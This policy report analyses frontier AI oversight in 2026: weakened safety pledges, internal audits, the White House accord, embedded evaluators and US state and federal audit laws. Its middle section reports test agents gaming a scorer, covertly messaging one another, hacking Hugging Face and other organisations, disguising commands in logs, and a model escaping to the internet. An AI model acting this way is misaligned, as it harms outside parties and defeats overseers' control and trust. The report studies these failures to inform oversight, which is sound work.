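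Their comparison is also relevant to the shortage of experts. Auditing governance takes little specialised knowledge of machine learning, because auditors have long-established methods for checking who approved what and on which evidence. A developer could therefore start an audit without taking staff away from testing models or competing with regulators for the same few experts.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer now has an internal audit team for catastrophic risks. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that outside checks on developers mostly covered particular models and computer security. They saw little evidence that anyone was verifying whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Listed companies, which include Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and, since November 2026, Anthropic, normally have internal auditors. But those auditors can examine accounts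 and passwords without reviewing how the company decided that a model was safe.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but does not mention an internal audit team. It also calls for a third-party review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether the results were safe.

### Promises that companies changed

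Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do the latter alone.

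Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is already containing catastrophic risk, and it has to match them. In a close race where some rivals are careless, the case that worries critics most, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

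Anthropic says it gave up the pledge because, if careful companies stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports. GovAI is fairly sympathetic and thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it would not honour. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge on the basis of a forecast.

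*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the wider claim that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI gives no examples. Its claim is easy to confirm for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it offers nothing to check for Google. OpenAI had once said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company changed its framework so that it would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, does include Google, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among the companies whose conduct suggests to her that self-regulation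 is breaking down. She blames the arrangement rather than negligence, because companies under commercial pressure both write the rules and judge whether they have kept them.

Both confirmed changes made a company's caution depend on what its rivals do. The rule is therefore weakest under the most intense competition, when the company is most tempted to skimp on safety.

The record of promises to government is also mixed. Sixteen companies eventually made voluntary safety commitments to the White House under President Biden, and these remained in place after his successor rescinded his executive order on AI. Researchers later turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average company earned just over half the available points, while OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from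 theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Because the researchers scored disclosure, a company that protected its weights well but didn't say so publicly would also have scored badly.

In a newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models grew more powerful. The grades cover safety in general, so comparing them with the earlier percentages would not measure a decline.

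AI companies keep some of their safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building a method by January 2027 that could find holes in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but it had at least said in advance what would count as success.

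### Pauses that nobody outside ordered

The best evidence for internal reform is the work that AI companies paused or shelved in 2026. OpenAI's August pause came after the Hugging Face break-in. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a week after that incident.

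Anthropic followed on 30 November, moving the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones.

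OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which works because the company built it into the systems that run its models. OpenAI has also cut frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders would have struggled to make most of these changes, since they probably would not have known that a model still in training had found a way onto the internet. A law could require a company to pay for such monitoring, but its engineers would still have to decide what to monitor.

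It is unclear how much the pauses prove. OpenAI made two of its three decisions after something had already gone wrong. The stoppages with a known length lasted days or weeks, and none is known to have lost a company its position. Anthropic had plenty of money when it announced its delay, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with making sacrifices for safety, but suspects that in several cases other considerations, which the public could not see, forced it to act. Outsiders have no good way to settle such questions.

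Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to delay models, it delayed one anyway and presented this as a choice to hold itself to a higher standard. A voluntary delay gives others nothing to rely on, so this doesn't show that the pledge was unimportant.

AI companies have begun to ask for outside rules. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants common standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage, but does not say how to enforce them. Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

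Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still believes that one company's example can influence others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks to eleven other companies fits his account. OpenAI and Anthropic also each wrote exceptions for competition into their frameworks within a year of one another, which fits his account too, since weaker rules can also spread by example.

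### When managers can rewrite the rule

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two people sign the Risk Reports, so they draft the standard that the reports they sign must meet.

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. thezvi recounts that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's reports but agreed that the risk was low. Other changes loosened the policy. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled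 to read the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now guarantees the complete report only to a group of at least 200 and gives everyone else a lightly edited version. Its reason, that a growing company needs to protect sensitive information, is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

Safety frameworks need revision. Anthropic's original policy called for a full assessment every three months, but staff found that this led them to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, so the company lengthened the interval to six months. A rule written in 2023 should not dictate how companies test models in 2026. A change to the consequences of failing a test is more suspicious, particularly if a company makes it when a model is about to fail.

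Internal auditors could tell the board when a proposed change would excuse something the company had already failed to do. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken the safety goals it publishes alongside the policy merely because it cannot meet them. An auditor with access to draft amendments and test results could check whether it does this. But the auditor would report to the board, which approves the amendments and could pass one despite the auditor's objection.

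Managers can also reorganise the people who apply the rules. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An internal auditor could quickly settle this by finding out who now does the team's work and whom they report to.

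ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the group's blueprint for a federal law, separates two questions that self-regulation tends to treat as one: whether a developer follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. A company can make its framework easier to follow by weakening it. ARI would let approved private bodies help check compliance, but only the government would decide what is good enough, by setting minimum standards and updating them regularly. Technical requirements could change as the science improved, but each update would have to protect the public at least as well as the previous version.

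This would stop managers from lowering the standard on their own. It would also require officials to judge whether a developer's new method was as safe as the old one, often from evidence the developer had produced. ARI wants the government to carry out all the examinations itself at first, with its own funding and hiring powers, and to continue doing some permanently so its examiners keep their skills.

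## The 2026 agent break-ins and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The government examiners that ARI wants did not exist then, and three researchers from two nonprofits investigated instead, with OpenAI's permission. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators for longer periods, and six companies had signed a White House accord that included outside audits.

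### How the break-ins came to light

In early July, OpenAI started cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken that way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

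OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They had discovered within hours how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flags in the wrong way. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

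The models ran with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the meantime, agents had compromised more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI took this long even though it held the records of what its agents were doing.

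Other break-ins became public through admissions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face news, including one about the Australian Medicare breach, in which agents hacked a government website. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Hugging Face could warn others within days because it had noticed the attack itself. A victim that doesn't notice an attack has to wait for the developer to report it, and the developer may not know about it either. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts 80 incidents at the company that showed a loss of control.

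### Six days at OpenAI

METR, the nonprofit that had earlier reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. It sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The three were to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked them to include the question of whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

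Under the agreement, the investigators also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The public could therefore learn from their report what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If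 OpenAI had allowed only the first two days, their findings would have rested on a much smaller sample that the company had picked.

They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it themselves or run the internal model. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

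OpenAI could remove any information from the report that was not already public. In return, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable explanation in the text. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100.

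METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent described how another had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no outright lies in the analysis, though they were not confident they would have caught any.

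Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the check was only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied the evidence and one of its models did much of the reading. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, since agents had disguised commands in about 7% of the records, although all the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

METR itself had called for much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR considers a thorough investigation to require the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete records, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence of an American air-crash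 investigation, and suggested that, failing that, the law should require both after serious incidents. Some public bodies can already demand documents without a company's consent, including the Federal Trade Commission, which Reuters reported in September was investigating several AI developers.

### From pledge to pilot

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Altman said outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

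Anthropic announced later that month that it would bring in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for this work itself but thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from government. Anthropic was also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

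OpenAI had not yet announced its evaluators when a dispute broke out over how its staff communicated with third-party evaluators. CNBC reported in October that the company had dismissed three employees. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with the evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with external assessors.

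Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who gives an evaluator sensitive information may be both helping the evaluator and breaking company policy. For oversight to work, staff need to be able to know in advance what they may say. A law that protects employees who report to officials may not protect someone who talks to an evaluator such as METR, which is not a public authority.

On 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table lists their tasks, as described by ITPro, and the limits reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

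| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings |
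| METR | Alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

The assessors have more access than METR had in August, but much less than an employee has. Depending on the project, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, and few employees are likely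 to try after the October dismissals.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements from OpenAI about things they have heard informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is right that this arrangement does not fulfil Altman's promise, although it is reasonable for a pilot and OpenAI has good reasons to protect its most valuable code. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, approves of the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He worries that the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

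### What the accord commits companies to

President Trump and six technology executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

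The one-page text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It then sets out four layers of controls and audits. CNA, citing the White House's statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for each layer.

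| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
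| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and make sure managers fix problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The internal team closely resembles the internal audit function that Schuett proposed for frontier developers. Gomez and colleagues had found little sign that anyone was doing this work. If the companies give the team enough independence and technical access, the accord could fill that gap at all six within months.

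However, companies that miss the dates face no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review explains that it is not legally binding and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord does not define an independent auditor, although California's new registry of AI auditors may help with that. It also leaves open how auditors should test the controls, whether they should publish their reports and what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

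The order of the deadlines is awkward too, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards need to be in place. The auditor may therefore start work with little to audit against. The companies also write the standards themselves. The accord commits them to meet regularly and develop common ones, but a company could meet the January deadline with standards that it wrote alone and can easily pass.

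OpenAI has described its November programme as support for its accord commitments, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The programme's four projects focus mostly on alignment and monitoring, while the accord also covers biological and chemical threats. OpenAI may therefore need someone else to check its controls on those threats, or it may treat the four partial assessments as enough. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide whether they are enough.

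*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports divided opinion on the accord. The engineer Shri Narayanan says it balances regulation with room to innovate. The computer scientist Robin Jia is sceptical of placing so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risk. The article also notes that some of the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

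The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so it could become a draft for legislation. Companies that have spent a year building internal teams and hiring auditors would find it harder to argue that a law requiring them was impractical. They could also argue that the voluntary version was working and that no law was needed. The audit reports would be the evidence for judging that claim, but the companies don't have to publish them.

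### Evaluators as a stopgap

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September that the government should empower third-party evaluators because it could not keep up with developers alone. He wants evaluators to have secure access so they can investigate incidents and continuously monitor a company's safety practices. A few of them would work in the company's offices, where they could read its internal messages, examine its logs, question its executives and contact federal agencies directly. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, he wants oversight to cover the whole company, because a company can make a dangerous decision about how to set up a training run long before there is a finished model to test.

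Leicht's main reason is that the government lacks the people. He credits the National Security Agency with some ability to test models. He also praises the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, but thinks politics within the department has weakened CAISI. Several parts of the government are also competing to run AI policy. If one built up expertise and then lost, that expertise might be wasted, whereas an outside evaluator could work for whichever won.

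He also thinks that developers' staff would talk more freely to evaluators they already know than to officials. He does not want government officials sitting inside private companies, an arrangement he compares to the Chinese Communist Party's practice. Evaluators would have no power to give orders, so the government would still have to decide what to do about their findings.

Leicht would prefer a law but does not expect one in time, given the November elections and the likelihood of a divided government. In the meantime, the White House could tell developers what it wants. He believes they would comply because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings with a lawsuit, and because Meta and xAI value their relationship with the administration. He admits this is an objectionable way to govern, and that anyone who distrusts the administration will be less comfortable with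 it than with a law.

The autumn's events support Leicht's view of speed. The accord was roughly the kind of request he had in mind, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators within seven weeks. A federal agency would have struggled to recruit and clear comparable staff in that time. But the White House asked for much less than he proposed. Each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates their access, and the evaluators report to its board rather than to an official who could act on their findings.

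Size is a difficulty, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. If it served all six signatories, it would have about eight people for each, including those who do not evaluate models. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, that Apollo Research is getting there, and that the other, more specialised groups are still far from it. He therefore wants the field to grow quickly, partly because the government should not depend on a single organisation. But Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. Evaluators would be recruiting from the same small pool as the government, though they can probably hire faster and pay more.

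Funding has become less scarce. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. Developers still raise far more. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, more than a thousand times METR's new commitments.

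Computing costs also make it hard for evaluators to be independent. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. At that rate, a year of continuous work at one developer would cost about $24 million, or a third of what METR had just raised. Continuous oversight would probably be less intensive than an emergency investigation, but an evaluator that paid for its own computing at several developers could still spend its budget quickly. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with, and that evaluators without such relationships often cannot get full access to models and data. She would prefer a network of university and nonprofit institutes with stable funding and their own computers, which would be more independent but take much longer to build.

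An evaluator that refuses payment can still be captured, because it needs developers to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee and still felt this pressure, so an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has even more reason to be careful.

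Leicht replies that capture is a bigger problem while developers can choose whether to let evaluators in. Once the government requires access, he argues, evaluators can annoy developers without losing it. He accepts that friendships will still influence evaluators and suggests rotating staff. The accord has not tested his argument, since developers still decide whether to let evaluators in. A requirement would help only if developers could not replace a critical evaluator with a milder one.

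His proposal is more convincing for investigations than for continuous oversight. An investigation has a defined subject and an end, and METR produced a useful one within a month, even on restrictive terms. Continuous oversight needs someone in government who can understand a warning and act on it, and Leicht concedes that the government will need its own experts to oversee the evaluators. He thinks this would be easier than overseeing the training of frontier models. That seems right, and a few capable officials could accomplish a lot this way. But the government would have to start hiring them now, while the stopgap is in place, or it would still depend on the evaluators when the stopgap was supposed to end.

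### An industry body

Leicht also considers a self-regulatory organisation as a more permanent home for the evaluators. Developers would agree minimum standards, and outside organisations approved by the body would check whether developers met them. The idea resembles Hassabis's proposal for a version of FINRA and circulated at the Treasury under several names. American nuclear operators created a body of this kind after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

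In September, many observers expected that the AI version would either not happen or have little power to enforce its rules. They also worried that members sceptical of safety concerns would weaken the standards. Leicht is more hopeful, provided the government guides the work, and sees the body as a step between informal White House requests and a law.

Parts of such a system now exist. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. The accord's signatories have also agreed to develop common standards. But they set no date on 3 December for creating a self-regulatory body. The companies have no joint staff to inspect them and no agreed way to punish a member that falls short. Microsoft attended the signing but is not a party to the accord. For now, each signatory will hire its own auditor and have its own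 directors judge the results.

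## American laws on frontier developers and their auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord pick their own auditors, and no agency supervises the work. State legislators have begun to require audits by law. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From January 2028, the largest frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York.

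### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 borrow most of these requirements, and SB 315 also uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue (Cooley, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because the companies will operate their models in all three states.

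| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | State emergency office receives reports; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
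| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue; outside auditors | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditor; emergency agency and attorney general receive incident reports | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for repeat violations |
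| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Auditors | Register from 2029; stay independent of clients; keep records for ten years | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 | Developers in three tiers; licensed IVOs | Safety framework, incident reports and yearly audit; continuous assessment of the largest | Commerce Department, auditors and IVOs | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
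| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers, operators of large computing clusters, auditors | Reasonable care against catastrophic harm; ability to shut a model down; yearly audit | Private auditor and attorney general | For violations that caused serious harm, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations |

SB 315's rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers apply from January 2027, while developers have until January 2028 to publish a framework and arrange an audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

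Attempts to require outside checks had already failed in two states. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act included such a requirement, which met fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Yet SB 315 passed within a year with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may have helped. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the whole policy debate has shifted remarkably since then.

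SB 1047 would have reached further than any of the three. It would have required companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model to identify their customers, so someone other than the developer would have known about a large training run before it produced a model. The bill would also have barred auditors from knowingly misstating their findings. One of its most controversial provisions required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept it.

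### Rules for the auditors

Illinois requires audits, while California has regulated the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires any company to hire an auditor, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

Under AB 1405, from January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law unless they have registered with the Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who held material responsibility at the client for the subject of that audit within the previous 12 months.

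The 12-month rule will matter because the field is small and people often move between developers, evaluators and government. Someone who ran a developer's biological safety tests could not leave in June and audit those tests in September. But the rules cover only audits tied to compliance with state law, so they would probably not have applied to METR's August investigation at OpenAI, which set out to explain an attack.

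Under AB 1405, a registered auditor will have to report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what problems need fixing and what the audit could not cover. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to describe the limits of its work.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. An IVO must report every year on its methods, its governance and the funding that bears on its independence. An audit under the law gives a developer only modest help in a later lawsuit, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

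Newsom's executive order of 18 September, N-9-26, made some of the deadlines about a year earlier. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs. The date for the auditor registry is less certain, because the summary on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027.

The order also asked the agency to consult national experts on four stronger measures: placing IVOs inside frontier developers, having IVOs verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and expanding incident reports to cover loss of control. The kill switch proposal had seemed abandoned when CSIS finished its comparison in June. The state published its recommendations for further laws in November.

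A voluntary scheme may attract few customers if the legal benefit is this small. Some could come from Illinois, where developers that need an auditor in 2028 may prefer one that California has already vetted, especially since the Californian agency must, where possible, let companies reuse substantially similar audits.

Other states are moving more cautiously. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Virginia has told officials to study whether an IVO system would work but has not imposed any requirements. Connecticut has provided for an IVO pilot alongside SB 5, the broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed this year. A pilot could at least show how many qualified organisations apply, which nobody yet knows.

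### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in the House on 23 July. A Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, praised it for covering "only the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts these companies into tiers:

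- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report when it released the model, and would tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had taken in more than $50 million, would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed the framework.
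- A developer that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment.

This is close to the mixed approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan called a sensible intermediate step. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a smaller company built a dangerous model on a modest budget, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

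To get a licence, an IVO would submit its testing methods and its staff's qualifications, and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

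Unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI, an IVO would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access. Officials could read the IVO's full findings, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident.

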